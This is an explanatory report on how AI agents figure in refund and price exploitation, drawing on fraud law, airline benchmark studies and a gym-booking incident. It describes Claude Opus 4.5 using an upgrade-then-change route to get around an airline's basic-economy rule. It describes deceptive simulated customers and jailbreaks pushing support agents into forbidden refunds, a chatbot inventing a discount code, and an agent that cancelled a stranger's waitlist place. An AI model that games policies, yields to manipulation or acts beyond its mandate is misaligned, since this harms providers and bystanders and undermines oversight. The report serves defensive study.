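# Refund and price-exploitation fraud by AI agents against online providers

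## What refund and price exploitation is, and what an AI agent adds

Refund and price exploitation means getting a refund, discount or price that an online seller never meant to give. People did this long before AI. A shopper might order three televisions listed by mistake at a tenth of their usual price, use a student code without being a student, or report a parcel missing after receiving it. AI agents can now do both the shopping and the complaining. These are programs built on language models that browse, buy, send messages and take other actions to reach a goal. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the provider is the shop, platform, airline or other service that sets the price or pays the refund.

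*SoK*, a survey of security in agent-run commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four levels of delegation to an agent. At the first level, the agent only gives advice. At the second, it carries out types of transaction that a human has approved beforehand, and at the third, a broad range of transactions with periodic human review. At the fourth, it works from high-level goals alone. A human is less likely to read a refund claim before it reaches the provider at the higher levels.

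### One order, from price to chargeback

Suppose a shop means to sell a ceramic lamp for $60, but an employee types $6 into the catalogue. The shop assumes that catalogue prices are intended, and ordinary checkout software tests only whether the basket matches the catalogue, so it will confirm the sale at $6.

The customer enters a code that gives new customers 20 per cent off, and the total falls to $48. The shop assumes that she has never bought from it before. It can easily check only that the code exists and has not expired, and that this account has not used it, so in practice it treats any new account as a new customer.

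Her card issuer then approves the payment, and the shop takes the approval as a sign that the cardholder wants the lamp. That inference is weaker when an agent does the buying. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* points out that an agent may use the right credentials on the right account and still buy something its user never intended. When the parcel is delivered, the courier's scan shows that it reached an address, but not what condition the lamp is in.

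A few days later the customer writes that the lamp arrived cracked, and attaches a photograph. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about how Chinese platforms such as Taobao and Pinduoduo handle such claims. The platforms assume that a buyer's photograph shows the item accurately. Their software mostly checks the size of the claim, the account's history and certain keywords in the buyer's messages, rather than the photograph. One platform worker said that refunds without a return are approved more or less directly up to 20 yuan, about three dollars, and that the platform books them as an internal loss. A merchant said that a normal account gets its first few refund requests approved directly. A $48 claim is well above the 20-yuan limit and might reach a human reviewer, but other merchants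 described systems that pay on a simple description, sometimes before the returned goods arrive. These are recollections from one country, and the merchants have reason to complain, but the platform workers' accounts of the approval rules support theirs.

If the shop refuses, a customer who paid by card can ask her bank for a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute. The bank starts with her description of what she ordered and received, and the shop responds with order records and proof of delivery. (Chinese buyers mostly pay the platform by debit or mobile wallet, so their disputes stay with the platform.) Who bears the $48 depends on the payment rules.

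The shop's loss is different from the amount it refunds. If the lamp cost the shop $30 and postage cost $5, a false claim leaves the shop $35 worse off than if nobody had ordered, and $48 worse off than if the customer had paid and made no claim.

### Three openings

A pricing error is a price that the provider's system shows or accepts but the provider did not intend. It can happen without anyone lying. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes a car dealership whose chatbot offered a customer the wrong trade-in price, which the dealership then honoured. Such errors get through because the system does not compare the price with an independent estimate of the item's value. A provider can fix this by holding any quote outside a set range until an employee has reviewed it.

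Promotional codes lower the price, usually for a limited group or a limited number of uses. They are open to abuse when the provider's software cannot check who belongs to the intended group. Zhang's interviewees described organised groups that get round the demographic limits on coupons and register many accounts to collect the same discount. Others order enough to trigger a bulk discount and then return most of the order. A shop can prevent this by recalculating the discount when the customer returns goods.

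The third opening is the refund verification gap. A verification gap is a condition that the provider relies on but does not check before it gives a price, a booking or a refund. In the lamp example, the condition is that the lamp is broken. The provider could settle most of the doubt by asking for the lamp back. But for cheap goods, return postage and handling can cost more than the claim is worth, so many providers deliberately leave this gap open.

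### Bargaining, policy gaps, breach and fraud

The size of the saving does not show whether the conduct was wrong. An agent that offers $45 for a $60 lamp and threatens to shop elsewhere is bargaining hard, which some sellers invite. Fortune (2024) reported that Nibble, a startup whose chatbot haggles with customers, had sold its technology to more than 200 sellers of jewelry, furniture and car parts.

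A policy gap is a course of action that the wording of a provider's rules allows but their purpose does not. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an airline ticket that allows cabin upgrades but not flight changes. AI agents that read the same rules disagreed about whether upgrading first makes the flight changeable. A customer who openly asks for the upgrade and then for the change has not lied, even if the airline objects to the result.

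A customer breaches the terms of sale if she orders two lamps, in her own name and to her own address, when the shop limits them to one per household but the checkout fails to enforce the limit. The shop may be entitled to cancel the order or close her account. One could argue that placing the order implied she was keeping to the limit, but that would be a weak basis for a criminal charge. By contrast, a customer who claims a $48 refund for an undamaged lamp using a fake picture of a crack is clearly committing fraud. The trade uses the looser term "refund abuse" for any refund obtained against the provider's rules, whether or not it is criminal.

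### What makes it fraud

Fraud usually has three elements: a false representation, a state of mind, and a gain or loss. A representation is a statement of fact, made in words or implied by conduct, on which another party may act. The United Kingdom's *Fraud Act 2006* requires little else. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a representation that is untrue or misleading, knowing that it is or might be, and intending to make a gain or to cause a loss or the risk of one. Users who let an agent word a complaint and suspect that it exaggerates could therefore meet the knowledge requirement, although a prosecutor would still have to show that the user made the representation.

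A refund claim that the shop rejects can still be a crime, because the *Fraud Act 2006* does not require the person to gain anything, according to its official explanatory notes. The shop does not have to believe the statement either. In the notes' example, someone who misuses a credit card represents, by presenting it, that he has authority to use it, and it makes no difference whether the merchant believes him. The Act also covers statements that a person submits to a machine with no human at the other end. Section 11, which does not mention false representation, creates a separate offence of obtaining services such as a flight or a hotel night by a dishonest act while intending not to pay in full.

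American federal law reaches a similar result in a different way. The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model jury instruction, requires a scheme to obtain money or property by false statements, an intent to "deceive and cheat", and the use of interstate or foreign wire communications. The false statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing someone to part with money or property, but prosecutors need not prove that anyone relied on it. The commentary adds, citing a mortgage case, that a lender's negligence in verifying an application is no defence. If courts apply that reasoning to refunds, a shop's failure to check a photograph will not be a defence for the person who faked it.

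Some laws also require that the lie deceived somebody. Section 263 of the German Criminal Code, in juris's English translation, applies to a person who damages another's assets by "causing or maintaining an error". Refund software is hard to describe as being in error in that sense, since it has no beliefs. Section 263a covers such cases with a separate offence of influencing the result of data processing, for instance by using incorrect data. In *Renault v FleetPro*, English judges also faced the question of whether a computer can be deceived.

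### Four ways an agent comes to take part

In the simplest case, the user tells the agent to lie. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In one task, a player reports the roll of a die and earns more for higher numbers. When told to cheat outright, human go-betweens complied 42 per cent of the time and the language model GPT-4 93 per cent. In a tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. GPT-4 and the other models in these studies are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own prompt, which gives a shop limited protection because a dishonest user will leave it out.

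In the second route the user gives only a goal and the agent finds the means. One example is the request "move me to the top of the list" in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was harmless* (2026). Agents can notice what such an instruction leaves open. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found models that recognised an ambiguity and used it to their own advantage. The Max Planck studies suggest that users like the vagueness. In those studies, 95 per cent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with between 12 and 16 per cent of those who only had to set a machine's priority on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The people setting the scale never had to write "cheat", but they could see what it was for, so it is difficult to treat every vague instruction as innocent.

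A third party can also redirect the agent, usually through prompt injection. The third party plants text in something the agent reads, such as a product listing or a review, and the agent treats it as an instruction. The victim is often the user, who ends up buying from the wrong seller or buying too much. Hogan Lovells also describes third parties causing agents to place and cancel orders repeatedly, which disrupts the provider's business, and the user may not know it is happening.

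Finally, someone may talk the provider's own agent into giving a refund or discount. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts a social media post about a small British shop whose customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to grant an 80 per cent discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua adds that the chatbot had made up the discount code, that the code did not work, and that the customer threatened to sue. The owner later said he had refunded the customer. The owner is the only source for this account, but controlled tests make it plausible. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, found that simulated dishonest customers could often get support agents to break cancellation rules.

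Part of the problem is that many such systems state the company's policy only as text in the agent's instructions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) argues that this is not enough even with honest customers. It proposes a second program that reads the conversation and blocks a refund or booking until the agent has taken required steps, such as verifying the customer's identity. This program cannot correct a badly written policy. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "compliant but wrong" for an agent that follows the text faithfully and still does what the company did not want.

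### What automation changes

AI agents mainly lower the cost of an attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person values the half-hour a refund claim takes at $10. Ignoring the risk of punishment, a false claim for $48 is worth making only if it succeeds more than about one time in five. If an agent can file it for 20 cents, one success in 240 attempts covers the cost. A larger share of false claims would also change whether the provider should review them. If a human review costs $6 and catches every false claim, reviewing $48 claims saves money only if more than one in eight is false. Automatic approval therefore costs less than review when 2 per cent of claims are false, but more when 20 per cent are.

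The low cost also allows speed and persistence. The British customer spent an hour with a single chatbot, whereas an agent can hold many such conversations at once and never gets bored. Hogan Lovells expect agents to test combinations of promotional codes systematically and to repeat a cycle of purchase, complaint and refund. An agent can also operate more accounts than a person could keep track of. Deloitte's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) adds that an agent can change its tactics when a defence stops it. Deloitte advises companies on fraud, and its survey covered only 39 North American merchants, so it is better evidence of what worries them than of what happens. Of those merchants, 41 per cent saw refund and chargeback abuse as particularly vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, 15 per cent said the same of price manipulation, and 82 per cent said the same of automated phishing.

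AI agents leave much of this fraud unchanged. Each account still needs a means of payment and, for physical goods, an address, so limits per card or per device still partly work. Whether the lamp is cracked is still a matter of fact. Some refund abuse needs no AI: merchants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues also described buyers who tore holes in clothes and broke mirrors before photographing them. The legal elements of fraud are the same for one claim as for ten thousand, though the larger number makes it harder to claim a mistake.

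### Five questions for every case

The same questions are worth asking about each of the following cases, though the cases differ in most other ways. The British discount code case, if the owner's account is accurate, is one example of how those questions can be answered.

1. Who directed the agent? The customer steered the shop's own chatbot, which the owner had set up to answer questions outside working hours.
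2. What did anyone represent as fact? The customer pretended to be impressed by the chatbot's arithmetic, which is flattery more than a false claim about the order. The clearest false statement was the chatbot's, that the code was good.
3. To whom? The customer dealt with a program, and the program's false statement went to a human being.
4. Which check failed? Nothing stopped the chatbot from promising a discount it had no power to give. The checkout, which did not accept the code, worked.
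5. Who lost how much? The order ran to thousands of pounds, but the shop cancelled it and the owner says he returned the money, so the known loss is close to nothing.

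## Airline refund and change rules tested with AI agents

The only evidence for the British discount story is one shop owner's account. Simulated airlines provide stronger evidence because researchers can repeat the same request many times and check the database to see what the agent did. In one test, an agent found a way around an airline's rule on behalf of customers who had not lied to it. In another, simulated customers lied and got the change or refund they wanted more than half the time.

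### How the test works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulated airline that this work uses. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent under test works at the airline's service desk. Its instructions include a couple of pages of airline rules on bookings, changes, cancellations and compensation. It can call tools, which are small programs, to search for flights, book or cancel a reservation, or send a compensation voucher.

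A second language model plays the customer. It follows a brief, hidden from the agent, that sets out who the customer is, what she wants and what she will settle for. It cannot see which tools the agent calls. When the customer ends the conversation, a scoring program compares the airline's database with how it would look if the agent had handled the request correctly. The agent scores 1 if the two match and it has given the customer any figures she asked for, and 0 otherwise.

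Checking whether the outcome matches the expected one is easy and requires little judgment, but it works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, which Yao and colleagues aimed for when they wrote the customers' briefs. A match also doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy, because an agent that makes the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it breaks the policy and still scores 1.

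An airline handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so it needs an agent that is consistent as well as good on average. Yao and colleagues also measure pass^k, the chance that an agent gets the same task right in all of k attempts. If the agent succeeds in c runs out of n, that chance is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the number of ways to pick k successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight has a 75 per cent chance of getting one attempt right, but only a 15/70, or 21 per cent, chance of getting all of four attempts right.

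GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the model's instructions, and its score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent. Airline rules are arbitrary enough that an agent has to read them closely. The rules in the benchmark's simulated shop are closer to common sense, and the same deletion there lowered the model's score by less than five points.

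*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the airline and shop settings and added telephone support, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for her phone's airplane mode. Barres, Dong and colleagues also checked the simulated customers for mistakes. Those in the shop had an error rate of 40 per cent, with critical errors in 12 per cent, so some failures in these benchmarks are caused by the simulated customer rather than the agent.

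### Two ways round the basic-economy rule

Passengers in the simulated airline's economy and business cabins can change flights, but those in basic economy, the cheapest of its three cabins, cannot. Basic-economy passengers can change cabin if they pay the difference in fare. They can cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if they bought insurance and have a health or weather reason.

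Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), when basic-economy customers in tests asked for a different flight, the model looked for a way to give them one instead of simply refusing, although nobody had told it to. Sometimes it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". It also found that it could upgrade the customer to economy, change the flight, and then optionally move the customer back down, and in one such case it wrote that this "would be within policy".

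Some of the simulated customers had sad stories, such as one who needed to reschedule after a death in the family. In that case, the model's written reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Anthropic suggests that empathy drove the behaviour. That may be right, but a model's written reasoning is not necessarily the whole cause of what it does.

Whether cancelling and rebooking evades the airline's rules depends on the ticket. A customer who booked this morning has a right to cancel and can use the refund to book another flight. In a sample conversation from Yao and colleagues, the agent is supposed to refuse to change a basic-economy ticket and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. If the customer booked last month without insurance, cancelling breaks an explicit rule, even if it isn't called a modification. Upgrading the ticket first is harder to judge, because the policy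 allows every customer to take each step.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a customer pays $90 for a basic-economy seat on Monday's flight, when an economy seat costs $150. The fares in this example are invented, but the $60 gap is realistic for the benchmark, where economy on one sample flight costs $35 to $113 more than basic economy, depending on the day. The customer then has to fly on Wednesday instead, when basic economy costs $100 and economy costs $170. She cannot cancel because she booked last week and has no insurance.

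| What happens | What she pays in total | Her seat on Wednesday | Monday's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses and she buys a second ticket | $90 + $100 = $190 | Basic economy | Probably flies empty |
| The agent upgrades her, then changes the flight | $90 + $60 + $20 = $170 | Economy | Back on sale |
| The agent also downgrades her afterwards | $170 − $70 = $100 | Basic economy | Back on sale |

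The upgrade saves her $20 and gets her a better seat. The airline takes $20 less from her but can sell Monday's seat again. If it sells that seat for $90, it comes out $70 ahead, so it might welcome the upgrade on a single booking.

But if the airline refunds the fare difference when she downgrades, she has paid $100 in total, the same as if the rule did not exist.

The larger loss comes from customers who know about the upgrade route before they book. Part of what economy passengers pay for is the freedom to change flights. Suppose 100 travellers would each buy a $150 economy ticket to get that freedom, and ten of them will end up using it. If they all buy economy, the airline takes $15,000. If they know about the route, all 100 can buy basic economy for $9,000 in total, and the ten who need to change can pay $60 each to upgrade, so the airline takes $9,600. (Any fare difference on the new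 flight is the same either way.) The airline loses $5,400 even if nobody downgrades afterwards. A clerk who occasionally allows this for a grieving customer costs the airline very little, but an agent that allows it for everyone who asks largely removes the main restriction on basic economy.

### Failure or good service?

The scoring program counted the upgrade route as a failure because the benchmark's designers had specified refusal as the only correct outcome. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, presented the same conduct as a strength and called it "insightful (and legitimate)". It acknowledged that in other contexts a clever way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking, in which a model games a rule or goal in ways nobody intended. The system card describes the conduct in more measured terms, as exploiting a gap between the letter and the spirit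 of the instructions.

There is a decent case for the announcement's view. The airline wrote the rules, sets the price of an upgrade, and lets economy passengers change flights. A helpful human clerk might well suggest the same thing. The customer pays extra for the upgrade, and the agent has no particular reason to think the airline objects to selling it to her.

However, a ban on changing basic-economy flights has little point if any agent can get around it by upgrading the cabin and then changing the flight. The policy lets passengers change cabin "without changing the flights", which a strict reader could take to exclude an upgrade made only to allow a flight change. The agent was also working for the airline, and a clerk who suspected that the boss would object could ask first. The benchmark's policy, though, lets the agent transfer a customer to a human only when the request is beyond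 what the agent can do.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the AI blogger thezvi asks of this behaviour, "'aligned' to who?", and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. If the customer had sent her own agent, it would owe the airline no loyalty, and finding the upgrade route would be part of its job. For the airline's agent, the upgrade alone seems defensible, but adding a downgrade afterwards does not, since a temporary upgrade serves only to defeat the rule.

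On either view, this is a policy gap rather than fraud, because nobody lied and the airline's system held every relevant fact. But agents in simulated businesses have lied about refunds without being told to.

The behaviour stopped after Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the airline meant to prevent flight changes by any means, not just direct changes. This suggests that the model would follow the airline's intent when the policy stated it.

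Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and sent the fixes to the benchmark's developers. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70 to 77.4. The fixes covered other faults in the tasks, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the rise came from the policy gap. Anthropic has an interest in a correction that favours its newest model. But it also advises against using the original airline section to compare models or measure how well they follow policy, which seems sound advice for any test that marks an unforeseen solution as wrong.

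### Customers who lie

The standard simulated customers in τ-bench may ask for things they cannot have, but they do not plan how to get them. Nakash and colleagues at IBM built a system called CRAFT that replaces them with customers who plan their deception. One component identifies the rules that block a request, two more work out what the customer should pretend and what she should leave unsaid, and a fourth conducts the conversation. The tactics that worked were using false premises, omitting damaging facts, and persisting after a refusal.

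To find requests that the airline should refuse, the researchers ran an agent without any policy on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and looked for forbidden actions it took. This gave them 20 requests. They tried each one four times, so each percentage in the middle column below comes from 80 conversations. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent.

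| Simulated customer | Successful attempts | Requests that succeeded at least once in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65% |
| Fake instruction cancelling the policy | 47.5% | 70% |
| Plain insistence | 47.5% | 65% |
| Standard τ-bench customer | 42.5% | 60% |
| Generic jailbreak, a stock text telling a model to ignore its limits | 35.0% | 50% |

The 42.5 per cent may be the most worrying figure here, because that customer used no special tactics and the agent still took the forbidden action in 34 of 80 conversations. The generic jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking.

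Lying accounts for most of CRAFT's advantage. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component that plans the false premise, success fell from 70.0 to 46.6 per cent, close to the standard customer's rate. Removing the component that plans omissions lowered success only to 67.5 per cent. With both removed, success was 50.0 per cent, slightly higher than with only the false-premise component removed, but a difference of three or four points means little with only 20 requests.

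This case differs from Opus 4.5's upgrade because a real customer who knowingly made up an insurance policy to get a refund could be committing fraud, whether or not the agent believed her.

GPT-4o was not unusually easy to manipulate. Nakash and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and had each of the five models play the customer against all five, including itself. Across the 25 pairings, CRAFT succeeded in 61.1 per cent of attempts and the standard customer in 46.7 per cent.

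CRAFT did far worse against GPT-4o in the simulated shop than in the airline tests, succeeding in only 2.5 per cent of attempts over 30 tasks. In the shop, the researchers required the agent to verify a secret token before touching an order, and gave it a verification tool that always reported the token as invalid. A program therefore decided whether the check passed, whereas the airline's rules left the agent to decide whether it believed the customer. Qwen2.5 still skipped the check or ignored its result in 31.7 per cent of attempts.

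CRAFT's customers could read the agent's whole policy, an advantage that real customers may lack. Airlines publish their fare rules, but not necessarily the instructions they give their agents.

### Reminders in the prompt

Nakash and colleagues tested three defences that change the text the agent reads. Telling the agent that the policy outranks anything the customer writes reduced CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o from 70.0 to 57.5 per cent. Repeating the full policy before each reply reduced it to 52.5 per cent. Repeating only the rules relevant to the request worked best, reducing it to 36.2 per cent, perhaps because a short reminder is harder to overlook than a long one. The defences helped other models less. CRAFT still succeeded against Qwen2.5 in about 70 per cent of attempts under each defence, and its success rate against DeepSeek-V3 was slightly higher with each defence than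 without any.

A customer who fails can also start a new conversation. Even with the best defence, at least one of four attempts succeeded for 55 per cent of the requests to GPT-4o. The average for the five models was 76 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without a defence. Consistency is again the problem, because the airline can lose money if its agent agrees even once.

The chance of at least one success in four tries was 55 per cent. It would have been 83 per cent if each try had an independent 36.2 per cent chance of success. The gap means that some requests nearly always fail while others work quite often. An airline that tested its own agent this way could find out which rules are weak and move those out of the prompt first.

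### Later models

All five of CRAFT's models date from 2024. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* compares 13 agents on a cleaned version of the airline tasks. Their accuracy ranges from 32.1 to 83.1 per cent, and their compliance with policy from 0.67 to 0.99. More accurate agents mostly comply better. The most accurate agent has a compliance score of 0.98, and the three least accurate all score below 0.8, so the better agents do not seem to get their results by breaking the rules. The table's combined safety score is more lenient, at 0.81 even for the agent with the worst compliance.

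If 0.98 means that two conversations in 100 contain a breach, an airline with a million conversations a year would have 20,000 such conversations. The test used ordinary simulated customers, without CRAFT's planning.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that high scores on the existing tasks partly reflect how narrow those tasks are. Usually someone invents a customer's story and then works out which tools the agent needs. Keren and colleagues reversed the order. Their program generated thousands of plausible sequences of tool calls, chose 50 varied ones for the airline, and had a language model write a customer and a set of records to fit each. It then made the tasks harder by having customers be vaguer, give wrong information or demand things the policy forbids, and by adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer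 wanted.

When Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72 per cent on the corrected older tasks and 64 per cent on the new ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 57 to 49 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash from 72 to 34 per cent. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 56 per cent on the new tasks, so these scores depend considerably on which model plays the customer.

Those models are much newer than the ones in CRAFT, but the results do not show that they would resist a customer who lies. A failure in Keren and colleagues' tasks can be a wrong seat as well as a wrongful refund. An airline would most want to know how often a current model pays a customer who has planned how to deceive it, but neither test measures this.

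### Checks that the customer cannot argue with

Companies can already buy AI agents that pay refunds. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 30 November that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had added three functions to Amazon Connect Customer, its set of AI agents for customer service. *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel* (Boero, 2026) describes the aim as handling a customer's case all the way to the refund. A company using such a service has to decide which refund conditions the agent will judge and which the software will check.

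τ-bench happens to contain both designs. In the shop, the tool that exchanges goods looks up the order and returns an error unless the order exists, has arrived and contains the item in question. After one exchange it changes the order's status, so a second attempt fails. A customer may convince the agent that an undelivered parcel has arrived, but the exchange still will not go through.

The airline's tools for cancelling and changing flights have no such safeguard. According to the policy, "The API does not check these for the agent", so the tools carry out whatever the agent requests. If a customer convinces the agent that she bought insurance, she gets her refund, even if the insurance field in her reservation reads "no". Similarly, in the gym-booking case, the server did not enforce a limit.

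The agent weighs a rule in its prompt against other text, some of which the customer writes. A check inside the tool compares stored values that nothing the customer types can change, so it holds up as well on the fourth attempt as on the first. However, the check needs a record to compare with, and the airline has none for some conditions.

| Condition | What the tool can check |
|---|---|
| The customer booked less than 24 hours ago | The booking time in the reservation |
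| The airline cancelled the flight | The flight's status |
| The customer bought insurance | The insurance field in the reservation |
| The customer is ill | Nothing in the database |
| The ticket was originally basic economy | Nothing, unless the airline stores the original fare type |

A simple check of the cabin would not have stopped Opus 4.5, as the last row shows. A τ-bench reservation has a single field for the cabin, which reads "economy" after an upgrade, so a tool that checked it would approve the flight change. To close the policy gap, the airline first has to decide whether it objects to paid upgrades or only to the downgrade afterwards. It can then keep a record of the original fare type and have the tool enforce the decision.

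The tool, rather than the agent, should also set compensation amounts. Under the simulated airline's policy, certain customers who complain about a cancelled flight can get a voucher worth $100 per passenger, but the agent enters both the customer's identity and the amount into the voucher tool. A safer tool would accept only a reservation number, look up the flight, the customer's status and the number of passengers, calculate the amount, and block a second payment for the same flight. If a company cannot change its tools, it could put a separate blocking program such as PolicyGuard in front of them to do some of this work.

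Claims of illness are harder to verify because the airline can't check them against its database. It can ask for a doctor's note, pass the claim to an employee, or pay small claims on trust. If it pays on trust, it should at least count claims and refusals per customer instead of per conversation. Otherwise, a customer who was just refused can open a new chat and try a different story on an agent that has no record of the first.

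## The gym-booking agent and the law of computer access

The simulated airline's cancellation tool carried out any request from the agent because nobody had built the airline's rules into it. A real gym-booking system had a similar weakness. Australia's ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man's AI assistant had booked his gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed, then removed a stranger from a waitlist. No money changed hands, but the fault the agent found can also expose prices, discount codes and refunds at shops and airlines.

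### What the user asked and what the agent chose

Andrew Bird, a software developer, was using Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate websites, calendars and email for its user. Bird writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that popular classes at his gym filled up fast, and he wanted the agent to get him a place because he was tired of refreshing the page himself. He didn't ask it to look for security flaws, but it found that the booking software would accept reservations months before they were supposed to open.

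Later, when he was fourth on a waitlist, Bird asked whether the agent could move him up. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes the agent's reply that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The test had cancelled that person's place, and Bird was now third. He asked the agent to put the other person back, but it couldn't. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* adds that the displaced member would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the agent later acknowledged it should have done a dry run instead of sending a live request.

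Both times, Bird set the goal and the agent chose the method. An agent can honestly get someone into a popular class by booking as soon as it opens, but it can't move someone up a waitlist unless a person ahead drops out or the gym makes an exception. The right answer to Bird's second request was therefore probably no, and he had only asked whether it was possible. The agent could have told him about the missing check and left the queue alone. Cancelling the first person's place moved him up only one position, so he would have reached the top this way only if the agent had removed two more people.

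The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a statement the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) linked the incident to "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves an objective by taking a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. It advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, especially when those actions could affect other people.

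Most of the story relies on Bird's account and his agent's messages. The ABC did not name the gym or the software company, and the company declined to discuss security matters. Bird works for a firm that sells AI products to businesses, which made many readers sceptical. In his own article, he writes that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but he does not say that it did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, which dates the event to 30 April 2026, says only that the agent "reportedly" removed someone.

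### Ten attempts to repeat it

The security firm Aikido tested whether an agent would behave this way again. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes the experiment, which Aikido published on 25 August. Aikido built an imitation gym-booking application with the two faults from the news reports, connected it to OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, and held ten conversations with the agent, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls.

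The imitation website let members book only a week ahead, but the server behind it did not enforce the limit. The agent bypassed the limit in nine of the ten runs, in five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another made-up member's reservation. Aikido said its researchers never explicitly told the model to exploit a vulnerability.

The gap between nine and two may mean that the model is more careful when its action visibly harms another person, or that it noticed one fault more often than the other. With only ten runs, the rates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cancellation rate is about 3 to 56 per cent.

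Aikido tested one build of OpenClaw on one application. It also left off thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and said that more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually reject this kind of behaviour. Aikido's test can't show whether he is right, because it used only one model. It also can't confirm what happened at Bird's gym, because Aikido copied the faults from reports of his story, but it does make his account more believable. Anthropic had also warned when it released Opus 4.6 in February that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking first.

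### A rule on the page but not on the server

A booking website has two parts. The page runs in the member's browser and shows the calendar and the buttons. The server is the company's computer, which keeps the records and carries out requests. The set of requests it accepts from other programs is called its API. The page can grey out every date more than a week away, but the member controls the browser, and a program logged in as that member can send the server a request that the page doesn't offer. The limit is enforced only if the server also checks the date.

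Limits like this work well enough against most customers, who only use the page. Getting past them used to take some technical skill and motivation. An agent can use the API as easily as the buttons, so a user without that skill can now get past the limit without knowing it was there. The AI researcher Niusha Shafiabady told Information Age that the gym's vulnerability already existed and that the AI found it faster than a human would have.

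The waitlist problem was a different fault. The software apparently checked whether a member had permission to make a reservation or join a waitlist, but not whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. OWASP, which ranks common software security faults, put this kind of missing ownership check first in its 2023 list for APIs.

Online shops can make the same mistakes, and there they cost money.

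| Rule | How a shop leaves it to the page | Repair on the server |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp costs $60 | The page works out the total and the server accepts it | Calculate the total from the shop's own catalogue and ignore any total that arrives with the order |
| One use of a code per customer | The page hides the code box after the first use | Record each use and refuse a second, even if two orders arrive at the same moment |
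| Refunds within 30 days of delivery | The page removes the "return" button on day 31 | Compare the stored delivery date with the server's own clock |
| Customers can cancel only their own orders | The page lists only the customer's own orders | Check that the order belongs to the account making the request |

These repairs work equally well against a person, a script or an agent. TechRepublic also recommends giving agents login credentials that allow only what the task needs, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. Providers could also make some damage reversible. If the gym's software had held a cancelled place for ten minutes before moving everyone up, Bird could have put the other member back.

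### When nobody lied

The agent told the gym nothing false. It used Bird's account to request a class on a specific date and the cancellation of a specific reservation, and the server carried out both requests. An agent that sent a shop a made-up total would come closer to making a false representation, since the shop's system would treat the figure as its own price. Because the gym agent made no false statement, the legal question is whether the user or the agent had permission.

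In Australia, the federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, or to modify such data without authorisation. Data are restricted if an access control system, such as a login, protects them. The person must intend the access or change and know that it is unauthorised. Authorisation depends on whether the person is entitled to cause the access or change, so a missing check does not amount to permission.

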